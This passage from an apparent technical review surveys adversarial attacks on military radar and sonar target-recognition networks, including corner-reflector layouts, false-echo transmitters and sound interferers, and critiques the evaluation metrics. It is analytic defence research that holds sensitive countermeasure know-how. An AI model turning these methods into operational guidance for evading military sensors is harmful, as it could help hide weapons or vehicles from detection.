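| BTR-60 personnel carrier | 100% | 100% |

The attack failed completely on the BTR-60, which is hard to explain if the network is vulnerable in general. Cui and colleagues suspect that this vehicle's outline and texture are too distinctive for the network to mistake it for one of the others. If so, an attack's success depends partly on which other vehicles are in the training set.

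For the T-72, the attack always fooled DenseNet121, but fooled one transformer 16.7% of the time and another 30.6%. Doubling the number of rounds raised the second rate to 55.6%, so at least some of that transformer's apparent resistance came from stopping the search early.

Success also depended heavily on the viewing angle. When the researchers tested the altered T-72 at every degree, the average success rate across ten networks was 84.2% between 0° and 59° but 48.0% between 120° and 179°. The frontal armour contributed more than any other part.

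This attack resembles ordinary camouflage because it makes a vehicle reflect more like its surroundings. The random control suggests that the choice of facets matters, but a better control would have dimmed the whole vehicle evenly by the same amount. The study calls its images "real physics" examples, although it built no coating and does not identify materials that would give each facet the required reflectivity. Lemeire and colleagues mention that the material data RaySAR requires are scarce.

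### When the viewing angle is unknown

A vehicle's crew will rarely know exactly where an enemy radar will fly, and Lemeire and colleagues designed their attack for this situation. They work at Adelaide University in Australia, but the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the study, which makes it allied national research.

Their attack uses three-plate corner reflectors, each 30 centimetres on a side, which are small but very bright on radar. A standard formula for square plates, 12πa⁴/λ², where a is the side and λ here is the wavelength, gives a peak echo area of about 310 square metres at 9.6 GHz. Each reflector returns a strong echo over about 90° of azimuth, so four of them, pointed 90° apart, can cover the full circle.

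The software chooses the position and tilt of each reflector and one common rotation for the whole set. It searches for the layout with the highest average loss over many views, the same principle that designers of optical patches use. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of a population of trial layouts, combines them and adds random changes. The table gives the average success against AConvNet.

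| Reflectors | Knowledge of the viewing angle | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact | Up to 99.2% |
| 1 | Within 45° | 47.3% |
| 3 | None | 40.7% |
| 4 | None | 69.1% |
| 4, placed at random | None | 7.4% |
| 8 | None | 82.2% |

The random layout is a strong control because its reflectors are equally bright and cover the same directions. Its low success rate shows that, in this simulation, bright points alone do not confuse the classifier and the attack's success depends mostly on their positions. The first row helps in interpreting older studies, which generally assumed that the attacker knew the angle exactly. That assumption alone may explain many of their success rates near 100%.

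Layouts computed against AConvNet succeeded against AlexNet 76.9% of the time. Those computed against the other networks transferred less well, and MobileNetV2 was again the hardest to fool.

Several simplifications probably make the attack look more effective than it would be outdoors. In the simulation, the vehicle never blocks a reflector, so one that faces east still works on the west side of the hull. The simulation also omits echoes that bounce between hull and reflector. The images have no absolute brightness scale, so the researchers guessed that a reflector would appear half as bright as the vehicles' average peak brightness. In the Chinese scatterer tests, the attack succeeded less often when scatterers were much brighter or dimmer than intended.

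The layout would also be awkward to use because the attacker needs good estimates of the radar's technical settings and must place every reflector precisely. Reflectors at the computed positions may block a hatch, sight or turret. If the vehicle moves away from reflectors on the ground, the crew has to set them up again.

### False echoes from a transmitter

A transmitter can imitate a scatterer where there is no object by recording the radar's pulse and sending back a delayed copy. A delay of 2d/c makes the copy appear to come from a point d metres farther away, so one metre corresponds to 6.7 nanoseconds. To imitate a vehicle, the transmitter sends several copies with different delays and strengths.

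The sender must get the delay right for every pulse. Back-projection adds up echoes from the whole flight path, so the false point becomes sharp only if its phase changes from pulse to pulse as a real point's would. At 9.6 GHz, a timing error of about 50 trillionths of a second reverses the phase. The sender therefore needs to know the radar's frequency, timing and path accurately, and the task is harder if the radar varies its pulses unpredictably. The transmission may also reveal the sender's position.

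Unlike a reflector, a transmitter can place a false echo in the vehicle's shadow, because it produces the signal itself and does not rely on the dark ground to reflect one. Some scatterer positions that Ye and colleagues ruled out could therefore become usable again. Power is also less of a problem, because an ordinary echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, while the transmitter's signal travels only one way and weakens with the square.

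This kind of spoofing, like an inflatable tank, doesn't require a weakness in the recognition model. An adversarial version would compute echoes that change the label of a real vehicle. Lemeire and colleagues describe two related methods for doing this, SAR-PeGA and MIGAA, which use surfaces whose reflection can be switched electronically. SAR-PeGA searches for the sequence of phase changes that comes closest to a universal perturbation. Both methods exist only in simulation, and the surfaces are still under development.

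We have not checked the public record for trials of actual transmitters against real radar. Such trials may well exist, since false-target jamming is an established part of electronic warfare. A trial that fooled a radar would not by itself show how a recognition network would classify the resulting image.

### What the vehicle datasets do to the results

Most of these figures come from one collection of images, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and Air Force Research Laboratory produced in the 1990s. It contains measured radar images of real vehicles of ten types, taken from all sides. In the scatterer studies, however, the attacks were added to the images afterwards by computer.

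The standard test uses 2,747 images for training and 2,425 for testing. Peng and colleagues list a single serial number for each vehicle type, so the network sees the same individual T-72 in training and testing. The only planned difference between the two sets is the radar's downward angle, which is 17° for training and 15° for testing. According to Lemeire and colleagues, all the images of one type show the same physical scene. A network could therefore score well by learning to recognise a particular tank or the patch of ground under it.

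How researchers divide the images can make the task even easier. Lemeire and colleagues split the dataset into 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, which probably put nearly identical views in different parts. Their versions of five networks scored between 98.8% and 99.7%. The same five designs scored 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points lower in the Chinese study, which separated images taken at the two downward angles. Differences in training may explain some of the gap.

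High accuracy on such data is weak evidence of how a network would handle another T-72 in a wood or beside a building. The repetition in the data also makes the attack results harder to interpret. Cui and colleagues suspect that complex networks overfit the grainy background, which would make them unusually sensitive to a change in contrast between vehicle and ground. An army's network might be harder to fool, or have different weak points, if it were trained on more varied images. The repetition helps the attacker too. For the 2S1, the reflector layout succeeded on 72.9% of the images used to compute it and 71.0% of the rest, but all of them showed the same vehicle in the same place.

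Each MSTAR image has one vehicle near its centre, so these studies test recognition, not detection. The omission matters most for reflectors, because four bright corners make a vehicle easier for a prescreener to find. The vehicle would probably be detected but mislabelled, which may still be enough to attract a drone or an analyst.

A newer collection, SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment), pairs measured images of MSTAR vehicles with synthetic images computed from three-dimensional models. The Air Force Research Laboratory created it to study how well networks trained on simulations work on real radar data. Researchers could also use it to test how well attacks computed on simulated images work against networks trained on measured ones, since an enemy would often have to attack this way. None of the four attack studies used SAMPLE, and like MSTAR, it covers only a small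 selection of vehicles.

The closest known NATO work on recognition is by SET-283, the research task group on machine-learning ATR for radar images. The published abstracts of SET-283 and SET-288, another activity of the sensors committee, do not mention adversarial attacks. The full reports and the exact scope of SET-288 have not been checked, so either activity may have tested such attacks.

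## Attacks on sonar target recognition

A search up to October 2026 found no tests of adversarial attacks on sonar recognition published by CMRE, NATO's underwater sensing laboratory in Italy, or by any other NATO body. The nearest evidence is a simulation from the US Naval Postgraduate School in which a loudspeaker hides a submarine from a listening device. The other tests are from outside research and altered recorded data on a computer.

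There is little outside research either. The 2024 survey *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* counts four papers on adversarial attacks against sonar models and none on verification, which means proving mathematically that a model withstands every allowed change. One of the four, *Training with Noise Adversarial Network* (2020), trains a detector on generated noise to make it more reliable and involves no attacker. The count omits the American simulation.

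Allied laboratories have run conventional tests of sonar ATR. In allied national research, *Lessons learned from the DSTO Sonar ATR Challenge* (Fawcett and Connors, 2014) describes Canada's part in a recognition challenge that Australia's defence science organisation sponsored in 2013. CMRE has since demonstrated autonomous vehicles that survey the seabed, recognise mine-like objects and write a report for a person to read. The reader may never see the image of an object that the software rejected.

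### Mines by their shadows, ships by their sound

A side-scan sonar sends pulses of sound to both sides of the vehicle carrying it. The echoes from each pulse form one row of an image, and the rows build up as the vehicle moves. An object on the seabed appears as a bright echo, called the highlight, with a shadow behind it. On flat ground the shadow's length is hR/(H − h), where h is the object's height, R its horizontal distance from the sonar and H the sonar's height above the seabed. When the sonar is 10 metres above the seabed, an object half a metre tall casts a shadow 1.3 metres long at a distance of 25 metres and 2.6 metres long at 50.

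Synthetic aperture sonar, like synthetic aperture radar, combines echoes from successive positions to show finer detail. With either type of sonar, the model receives an image and predicts whether it contains a mine-like object.

Passive sonar target recognition identifies a vessel from the sound it emits. *Structural and Statistical Audio Texture Knowledge Distillation for Acoustic Classification* (2025) names two traditional ways of preparing the recording for a network, LOFAR and DEMON. LOFAR analysis produces a spectrogram, in which steady machinery noise appears as lines. DEMON analysis detects regular rises and falls in the loudness of the noise, which can reveal how fast a propeller turns. The network receives the resulting picture or a compressed version of it.

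### A loudspeaker beside the submarine

Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, asked whether an attacker could fool a passive sonar without touching its data. The US Office of Naval Research funded the study, so it is allied national research. A submarine emits a sound g, a separate device called the interferer emits a sound f, and the detector receives a mixture of the two. In simplified notation, the attack is

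maximise L(Φ(ŝ), y) over f, where ŝ = 10 log₁₀|F(Hᵢf + Hₛg)|².

Hᵢ and Hₛ describe how the water changes each sound on its way to the detector. F turns the mixture into a spectrogram, Φ is the recognition network and y is the correct label. The interferer may use only frequencies that a real loudspeaker could emit.

To find Hᵢ and Hₛ, the researchers used the wave equation to simulate how sound spreads. Because sounds add up in this equation, the researchers needed to solve it only once instead of at every step of the search. This made each evaluation of the loss about 67 to 137 times faster.

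Three networks, all originally designed for photographs, were trained on 80 pure tones between 10 and 800 Hz with added noise. A tone of 400 Hz or lower counted as the submarine and a higher one as harmless. Without the interferer, the networks classified between 95.9% and 97.8% of the test spectrograms correctly. With it, two networks got every spectrogram wrong and the third got one of 800 right.

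The researchers set no fixed limit on the strength of the interfering sound. To keep it weak, they checked every ten steps whether the label had changed, stopped if it had, and allowed at most 100 steps. In one example, a sound with about a tenth of the submarine's amplitude cut the network's confidence that a submarine was present from 99% to 0.01%. Half of the test tones were harmless, so the drop in accuracy includes false alarms as well as missed submarines.

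The test's biggest weakness is that Bassett and colleagues computed a new signal to fit each spectrogram, including its random noise. An attacker at sea cannot know in advance what noise will reach the detector. The researchers do not report replaying the signals over fresh noise, which would have shown how much of the effect depends on knowing the noise. They leave a signal that works regardless of background noise to future work.

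The geometry also makes the attack easier. From the coordinates in the paper, the interferer is about 8 metres from the submarine and the detector is 78 metres away, with all three in a straight line. A sonar with several hydrophones can often separate sounds by direction, but not when they arrive from the same direction. If the submarine turned until the interferer was beside it, the difference between the two path lengths would change by about 8 metres, or two wavelengths at 400 Hz. At any frequency the two sounds share, they would move in and out of phase during the turn, and a signal computed for the original position might stop working.

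The simulated water has no surface or seabed to reflect sound, and a single tone stands in for the submarine. Each column of the spectrogram covers about a hundredth of a second, too short to separate tones much less than 100 Hz apart, so the networks never received the fine pattern of lines that distinguishes real vessels. Bassett and colleagues reasonably call the experiments a proof of concept. They show that an attack can still reach the network after travelling through simulated water as sound, but not that it would work in the sea.

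Underwater sound propagation degrades target recognition even without an attacker. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025), apparently not NATO-sponsored, describes how attenuation and movement distort a ship's spectrum, and mentions double-digit losses of accuracy when the range or the shape of the seabed changes. An injected sound would go through the same distortions, so an attacker would have to compute it for many ranges and seabeds at once.

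### Altered recordings of real ships

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used recordings of real vessels in *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models*, a study from China's National University of Defense Technology conducted outside NATO sponsorship. They took the recordings from two public collections, ShipsEar and DeepShip, and cut them into five-second clips. The vessels are civilian, such as ferries, tugs, tankers and fishing boats, and ShipsEar also has a class for background noise. The researchers applied one-step and iterated gradient attacks to the spectrogram, with full knowledge of the model.

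The table shows accuracy on ShipsEar under the iterated attack. Strength is the size of one step, in units of the rescaled spectrogram. All four networks scored over 90% without an attack.

| Network | Strength 0.01 | Strength 0.02 | Strength 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.8% | 53.6% | 6.9% |
| DenseNet169 | 53.1% | 12.0% | 2.8% |
| STM (transformer) | 23.3% | 21.2% | 18.7% |
| UATRT (transformer) | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |

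STM levels off near chance, which is about 20% with five classes. The transformers look much weaker at low attack strength, but the comparison is uneven because Feng and colleagues rescaled the spectrograms to a standard deviation of 1 for the first two networks and 0.5 for the transformers. A step of the same size is therefore twice as large relative to the transformers' input. When they tried 0.5 on ResNet18, its resistance also dropped sharply.

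They also tested mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a more compressed input common in speech recognition, which were more robust at attack strengths below 0.04. That result is hard to interpret because the same attack strength does not correspond to the same change in the sound for both inputs.

Some errors would matter more than others. On DeepShip, the attacks caused many tankers to be classified as cargo ships, a mistake a navy might tolerate. On ShipsEar, they could make ResNet18 label a fishing boat as background noise and so miss the vessel entirely.

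The networks' high accuracy before the attack may be partly due to how the researchers divided the data. They cut the recordings into clips before assigning 70% of the clips to training and 30% to testing, so clips of the same ship on the same day could appear in both sets. When they analysed the networks, they found that DenseNet169 relied on features of the background noise. The same doubt applies to accuracy on the radar vehicle datasets.

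Feng and colleagues did not test the attack by playing sound through water. To do that, an attacker would first have to find a sound that produces the altered spectrogram, and there may not be one. The gradient attack raises some parts of the spectrogram and lowers others. A loudspeaker can easily add energy at a frequency, but it can remove energy only by cancelling the ship's sound, which requires precise timing. The paper describes the changes as imperceptible to human hearing, based on how the spectrograms look and on signal-to-noise ratios of roughly 15 to 24 decibels, but it reports no test with listeners.

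### Altered sonar images

For imaging sonar, the most detailed test is from Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024), in *ROSAR*, outside research with European Union funding. Their detector looks for harbour walls in side-scan images from the Portuguese port of Leixões. They used the iterated gradient attack with a limit in proportion to each pixel's brightness x:

(1 − ε)x ≤ x′ ≤ (1 + ε)x.

Here x′ is the altered pixel. The researchers looked for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeded within two minutes. The median was 0.0073, so for half of the detections a change of about 0.7% per pixel was enough. For a pixel with a brightness of 200 grey levels, that is about 1.5 levels. Because the limit is proportional to brightness, dark pixels can hardly change, so the attack mainly alters the bright parts of the image and barely affects the shadows. A mine detector that depends on shadows might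 therefore react differently.

A second attack could only darken certain rows of the image. It imitated a fault from a stormy survey, when the sonar came out of the water and left black lines across the image. Unlike the natural fault, the attack computed how much to darken each pixel in the chosen rows, and less than 5% was typically enough for the attack to succeed.

Aubard and colleagues attacked only the candidate box with the highest confidence. A detector may then report the next-best box, as with YOLOv3 on tanks, so some of the attacks counted as successes would not have hidden the wall.

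The researchers then retrained the detector on the attacked images, which nearly doubled the median ε in the first test, to 0.0137. The abstract does not mention that the retrained detector found fewer of the walls in clean images, 54% instead of 82%. False detections on those images fell from 76 to 15, and the researchers call the new detections more reliable. A minehunter would probably rather accept more false alarms than miss more mines, because a missed mine can sink a ship, while a false alarm only wastes time.

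The researchers also pasted adversarial patches onto the walls in 151 images and used these images to retrain the detector again. They give no figure for how often the patches fooled the detector.

*Lambertian-based Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning-based Underwater Side-Scan Sonar Image Classification* (2023), also from outside NATO-sponsored research, presents perturbations designed for sonar. They are based on a model in which the strength of an echo depends on the angle at which sound meets a surface. The changes in brightness therefore have a physical basis, but the attack still alters the image after the sonar has recorded it.

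### Altered mines and false ones

The search found no experiment in which anyone altered a real object to fool a network and then scanned it underwater. The chances of such an attack succeeding have to be inferred from how the sonar works.

An attacker could weaken a mine's highlight by coating it with sound-absorbing material, but the mine would still block the pulse and cast a shadow. Panels fixed to the mine could change the shadow's outline, but the outline also depends on the sonar's direction, and the shadow's length depends on the sonar's distance. The sonar's resolution also limits an attack. Aubard and colleagues' sharpest images show 150 metres of seabed, 75 on each side, in 6,552 pixels, or about 2.3 centimetres per pixel, so finer surface texture would be lost. Small computed differences in brightness would probably also be lost in the variation between pulses.

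Minehunting vehicles can pass the same object several times, so an attack has to work from several viewing angles, as in radar. If an altered mine fooled the model in 70% of views, and the views were independent, the chance of fooling it four times in a row would be only 24%. Views of one object are not independent, so the real figure could be much higher. In *Automatic recognition of underwater munitions from multi-view sonar surveys*, Bryan, Haines and colleagues (2022) developed a recognition method for such repeated views and tested it on simulated images, but not against adversarial attacks. Two of them work at the Norwegian defence laboratory FFI, which makes the study allied national research.

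Decoys look easier because a dummy mine of the right size and shape would have a genuine highlight and shadow from every side, and wouldn't need to exploit any weakness in the network. Gerg and Cowen, in *Exploring the impact of erroneous labels on SAS classifier performance*, warn that people who label sonar images can easily mistake harmless "confusers" for objects of interest if they have only the image to go by. A decoy would waste the minehunters' time but would not hide a real mine.

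A transmitter could also send false echoes to an imaging sonar. Making an echo appear one metre farther away requires a delay of 1.3 milliseconds, about 200,000 times longer than for radar, so the electronics could be much slower. Because the transmitter can only add sound, it could create a highlight but could not remove the seabed echoes behind it to make a shadow. A model that checks for both might reject the result.

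Navies have long used acoustic decoys that imitate a vessel's sound to deceive passive sonar operators and conventional processing. None of the adversarial studies tested a decoy against a recognition network. A decoy that fools a trained listener might fail against a network like DenseNet169 if the network has learned the background noise of its training recordings along with the sounds of the ships.

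## How robustness was measured

The camera, radar and sonar studies used different metrics. TNO reported a drop in mean average precision, most of the radar groups reported attack success rates, and the Chinese study of ship noise reported accuracy. The same attack on the same model can look strong by one metric and weak by another.

### Counting correct answers

Clean accuracy is the share of all test inputs that a model handles correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that it still handles correctly under a stated attack. The attack success rate leaves out the inputs that the model got wrong anyway. It is the share of inputs handled correctly before the attack that the model handles wrongly after it. If the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, then

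robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

Robust accuracy and attack success can rank the same two models differently. Suppose model A finds 95% of vehicles without an attack and 38% under attack, while model B finds 60% and 36%. A has the higher robust accuracy, but the attack succeeds 60% of the time against A and 40% of the time against B. B looks more robust by the second measure mainly because it had fewer correct answers to lose. An army would still be better off with A, which would find 89% of all vehicles if one in ten carried the adversarial pattern, compared with 58% for B.

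The choice of test images also affects the success rate. Ye and colleagues removed every radar image that any of their nine classifiers misclassified without an attack, then drew ten images of each vehicle type at random. Testing all nine classifiers on the same 100 images makes the comparison fair. But this selection leaves out the hardest images, where a weaker attack might have been enough, and the results don't show robust accuracy on the full test set. With only 100 images, a success rate near 50% also has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten percentage points.

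An attack is considered successful if it causes any wrong label. Mistaking a T-72 for another armoured vehicle therefore counts as much as mistaking it for a truck, though the two errors could matter very differently to a commander.

### Scoring a detector

A detector can miss an object, report one that isn't there or draw its box in the wrong place. In TNO's test, a box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

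These three figures depend on the score threshold, but average precision covers all thresholds. The tester ranks the boxes by score, works out the precision at each level of recall and takes the average. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all classes.

Suppose a scene contains two tanks, and a detector reports one tank with a score of 0.9, a bush with 0.8 and the other tank with 0.7. Precision is 100% when the detector has found one tank and 67% when it has found both, so average precision is about 0.83. An attack then lowers the second tank's score from 0.7 to 0.4. Average precision is still 0.83 because the order of the detections hasn't changed. But if the operator's screen only shows detections that score above a threshold of 0.5, the second tank no longer appears on it.

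In TNO's results, the weakest pattern lowered mAP from 0.59 to 0.39 but raised F1 from 0.71 to 0.77, because precision rose from 72% to 85%. The two measures probably used different scoring rules, since a detector that finds 72% of objects with 85% precision should have an average precision of at least 0.72 × 0.85 = 0.61 under the usual definition. A box with the wrong vehicle type may have counted as correct for F1 but not for mAP. If so, the weakest pattern made the detector confuse vehicle types but hid almost no vehicles.

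Measuring false alarms requires a separate test on scenes without vehicles. If every test image contains a vehicle, a model that always reports "vehicle" has a robust accuracy of 100%. The false alarm rate also has to be given per hour or per square kilometre to be much use to an operator. At 30 frames per second, one false detection per 1,000 frames amounts to 108 an hour.

Detection range is the greatest distance at which performance stays above a chosen level, often a 50% chance of detection. Van Lier and colleagues did not report a range, and their results by distance allow only a rough estimate because mAP is not a probability of detection. Without the pattern, mAP was 0.86 at 1,000 metres and 0.69 at 2,500, then about 0.5 at 3,000 and 3,500. With the pattern, it was 0.09 at 1,000 metres and never exceeded 0.15. If 0.5 is the lowest acceptable mAP, the pattern cuts the range from around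 three kilometres to less than one, which is shorter than any distance tested. For a vehicle approaching at 40 km/h, losing two kilometres of range reduces the warning time by three minutes.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a tester runs a detector on 200 images, each showing one vehicle. The tester runs it on each image without a patch, with a random patch, and with a computed patch of the same size in the same place.

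| Condition | Vehicles detected | Share of all 200 | Lost from the original 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 190 | 95% | |
| Random patch | 152 | 76% | 38 (20%) |
| Computed patch | 76 | 38% | 114 (60%) |

Clean accuracy is 95% and robust accuracy under the computed patch is 38%. The attack success rate is 114/190 = 60%, assuming that every vehicle detected with a patch was also detected without one. The 95% interval for this rate is

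0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 190),

or about 53% to 67%.

The random patch hides 20% of the vehicles that the detector had found, and the computed patch hides 60%. Covering alone therefore explains 20 of the 60 points, and the computed design adds the other 40. Someone with no knowledge of the model could achieve a third of the effect with a sheet of random colours.

The interval is correct only if the images are independent. If the 200 images came from ten short video clips, and the frames in each clip were nearly identical, the test would be closer to ten trials than to 200, and the interval would run from about 30% to 90%.

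In TNO's test, the circling vehicles drove at about 16 km/h and turned by only a sixth of a degree between frames. Van Lier and colleagues trained the detector on every 15th frame because neighbouring frames barely differ, but they measured the attack on all 1,800 frames of each video. The frames cover most viewing angles, but they are not 1,800 independent tests, and each vehicle type was represented by a single vehicle.

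### What a sound test needs

A test needs a stated threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Ye and colleagues give a clear one for radar. Their attacker wants a ground vehicle to escape recognition, but cannot break into the radar system and can only place scatterers on the vehicle. A 60% success rate under these limits is more worrying than the same rate for an attacker who can alter every pixel.

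A robustness test also needs a control pattern. TNO's shuffled pattern affected the detector more than its uniform noise did, probably because the training method pushes many pixels to the permitted limit, whereas uniform noise uses only half the limit on average. Shuffling is the better control because it keeps the same pixel values and changes only their arrangement.

Testers should increase the strength of the attack until the model fails. An attacker with no limit on changes to the image can always defeat the model, so if accuracy levels off well above chance, the attack is probably flawed. TNO's strongest pattern, at 11/255, reduced mAP to zero. Testing at several strengths also reveals cases where one model is more robust than another to weak attacks but less robust to strong ones.

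If the model has a defence, the test needs an adaptive attack, which an attacker designs with knowledge of that defence. Suppose the defender smooths every image with a filter M before the model receives it. An attacker who doesn't know this maximises L(θ, x + δ, y), and the filter may remove the fine detail on which the attack depends. An adaptive attacker instead maximises

L(θ, M(x + δ), y),

which favours broader changes that survive smoothing. If the defence is random, the attacker can average over many draws, just as patch designers average over many views. Some defences block the calculation of gradients, for example by rounding pixel values. The attacker can then replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.

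Without an adaptive attack, a test may show only that the defence works against an attacker who did not anticipate it. In the Chinese radar study, a median filter removed nearly all of the effect of one pixel attack, but the researchers apparently did not recompute the attack for the filter. If an attack transferred from another model works better than one computed directly against the defended model, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment with digits, the direct attack was probably too weak.

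The TNO detector and Ye and colleagues' classifiers had no special defence for an attack to adapt to, so their results describe undefended models.

An attacker often lacks the defender's model, so testers should also try the attack on models that they did not use to compute it, preferably ones with different designs and training data. To support a claim about a physical attack, testers also need field measurements in which they print and film the control pattern under the same conditions as the computed one.

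### How the main studies compare

The table compares eight attack studies, none of them NATO publications, on all of these points except adaptive attacks. A dash means the result is missing, though someone may still have run the test.

| Study | What the attacker can do | Control | Strengths | Unseen models | Field measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Lier and colleagues | Alter every pixel within a limit | Uniform noise and shuffled pattern | Eight limits | Yes, but the imagery changed too | No, digital attack |
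| Hartnett and colleagues | Place a printed patch in the scene | — | — | Yes | Yes, mostly from about 120 metres |
| Woo and Lee | Put printed patches on or around a car | Random pattern, in simulation only | — | — | Yes, from about 40 and 60 metres |
| Peng and colleagues | Add scatterers on the vehicle or in its shadow | — | One to three scatterers | Yes | No, simulated |
| Ye and colleagues | Add scatterers on the vehicle | Earlier attack, but no known random control | One to three scatterers | — | No, simulated |
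| Cui and colleagues | Change how strongly surfaces reflect | Random changes | — | — | No, simulated |
| Lemeire and colleagues | Place corner reflectors | Random layout | One to eight reflectors | Yes | No, simulated |
| Bassett and colleagues | Play a sound near a submarine | — | No fixed limit | — | No, simulated |

Lemeire and colleagues meet most of the requirements, but only in simulation. The two teams that worked outdoors have no known field result for a random pattern. So no study in the table shows how much a computed design adds to plain covering under real conditions, which an army would need to know before printing one.

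### Human observers and algorithms

Camouflage testers have dealt with some of these problems for decades, using people as the detectors. A published procedure from the US Army Test and Evaluation Command, which this report classes as allied national research, sets out several ways to test camouflage with human observers. In a typical trial, observers search a landscape or a set of images, some of which contain no target. The testers record who finds the target, from how far away and after how long. The Dutch camouflage study that compared people with a YOLO network used search time and conspicuity, a measure of how strongly an object stands out from its surroundings.

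False reports matter here too, because an observer who calls out at every bush will find most of the vehicles. A common statistic for separating skill from eagerness is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. An observer with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has a d′ of 1.68. Another with 95% hits and 50% false alarms has a d′ of 1.64, and so is no better at telling vehicles from bushes despite finding more vehicles. Lowering an algorithm's score threshold has a similar effect to making an observer more eager.

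*A Multispectral Camouflage Net Evaluation Capability*, allied national research from the Belgian Royal Military Academy, proposes testing camouflage nets indoors first and in the field last, because field trials are expensive and the weather changes during them. Testers would measure a net's radar properties in a room that absorbs stray radio waves and its visible and infrared properties in a laboratory. The same order would suit adversarial patterns, since an indoor test could eliminate weak designs cheaply.

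Replacing the human observer with an algorithm changes more than the cost. Range predictions for thermal cameras often have the human eye built into them. They estimate how much detail a viewer can resolve on the target, roughly

V = T√A / R,

where A is the target's visible area, R is its distance and T is the amount of detail that the camera and eye together resolve per unit of angle. T includes the contrast threshold of an average eye, which researchers measured in perception studies. Software works directly on pixel values and has no such threshold.

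In one standard test of thermal cameras, an observer says which of four ways a triangle is pointing. *Comparison for thermal imager performance assessment* (2024), whose sponsorship is unclear, compares this test with YOLO-based detection and describes it as an open question whether the test also predicts how well a camera will work with automatic target recognition. Even a good match would concern only image quality, not adversarial robustness, because a camera that produces sharper images of a vehicle may also produce sharper images of the adversarial pattern on it.

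Comparisons between people and algorithms have given different results over time. Weber's *Comparison of human observer and algorithmic target detection in nonurban forward-looking infrared* (2005), probably allied national research, found that an algorithm detected most of the same targets as people but produced many more false alarms at any useful level of performance. The algorithm's confidence was also a poor guide to whether a detection was correct. *Comparing human performance on target localization* (2024), which is outside research, suggests that AI now detects objects at long range in long-wave infrared more accurately than people do. Software might therefore detect a vehicle at three kilometres even if the vehicle passed a camouflage trial with human observers at that distance.

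An algorithm also counts as a single observer, however many images it processes. A trial with 30 people shows how much people differ, but 30 runs of the same network on the same image normally produce the same result. To measure how much networks differ, testers have to train several with different starting values and different data. They also need to keep the test network from the camouflage designer, who could otherwise use its gradients to tune a pattern until it passes, even though the pattern may fail against every other network. Human observers don't pose this problem because nobody can compute a pattern from their gradients.

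Judging by their titles, two NATO research task groups work on these questions. SCI-325's title in the NATO STO programme is about assessing the camouflage and deception of military equipment in field trials on land. SET-330 is titled "Algorithms as Observers: The Future of Imaging System Design, Modeling, and Testing". A brief search by name found no reports or results from either group, so this report can't attribute any proposed methods or findings to them.

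SCI-325's subject is close to the field measurement that most of the attack studies lack. SET-330's title covers designing and testing cameras for use with software, which need not involve an opponent. Neither title mentions adversarial attacks. The triangle study and SET-330 address a similar question but have no other connection.

### From test scores to missions

The share of vehicles detected on a mission may differ from the robust accuracy of 38%, because the system may look at each vehicle many times and the result depends on how it combines those looks. The following calculations use the invented detector from the worked example and assume that the looks are independent.

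If one detection in ten looks is enough to raise an alert, the chance of an alert is 1 − 0.62¹⁰, or about 99%. But many systems wait for repeated detections to avoid false alarms. Requiring three detections in five looks lowers the chance to about 28%, below the 38% for a single look. Without a patch, the same rule would detect the vehicle more than 99% of the time. The same robust accuracy can therefore result in near-certain detection or in a miss most of the time, depending on the alert rule.

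Repeated looks at a target are not independent in practice, as with repeated sonar passes over a mine, so an adversarial pattern that works once will often work again. Weber found that a majority vote among human observers significantly reduced false alarms. If three people each make a false report 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together only 2.8% of the time. A vote among three copies of one network has no such benefit, because they all make the same error when they process the same frame.

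A second sensor helps more if the attack does not affect it. Suppose a thermal camera detects 80% of the vehicles with or without the printed patch, and its misses are independent of the daylight camera's. A system that accepts a detection from either camera finds 88% of the vehicles. Requiring both cameras to agree protects against decoys but makes vehicles easier to hide, because the system then finds only 30% of them, fewer than the attacked camera finds alone.

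The operator's effect depends on what the operator watches. Someone who watches the full video may notice a tank that the software missed, especially if it has a garish patch on its roof. Someone responsible for several video streams may look only at the software's alerts, and so won't see the missed tank because it triggers no alert. An operator can reject false detections, but after rejecting many may also reject a real tank.

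A mission-level test would measure how long it takes someone to correctly report the vehicle, how many vehicles go unreported, and how often a weapon or a search is wasted on a decoy. None of the eight studies' published designs includes an operator acting on the software's output. The studies' scores can help compare attacks on a model under the same conditions. Converting those scores into mission outcomes requires the system's rules for combining repeated looks and different sensors, which armed forces have good reason to keep secret.

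## Which defences were tested

The only known test of a defence in a NATO publication is in the Johns Hopkins paper for the IST-190 symposium. Its best attempt to detect hidden responses planted in a model had an accuracy only slightly above 20%. Allied and outside researchers report better figures for other defences, mostly on radar images, but they often tested against noise or against an attacker who had not prepared for the defence.

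NATO has a research task group on defence against adversarial attacks, IST-221. NATO STO's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024* (2024) lists SET-336 as a lecture series titled "Artificially Intelligent Military Situational Awareness". A few web searches by name found no results from either activity, but they would have missed papers that do not mention it.

*Robustness of Machine Learning Systems* (Brink, van Stijn and colleagues, 2024), allied national research for TNO, reviews existing defences and provides a framework for sorting them. Tests of those defences on target recognition are much rarer.

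### Control of the training data

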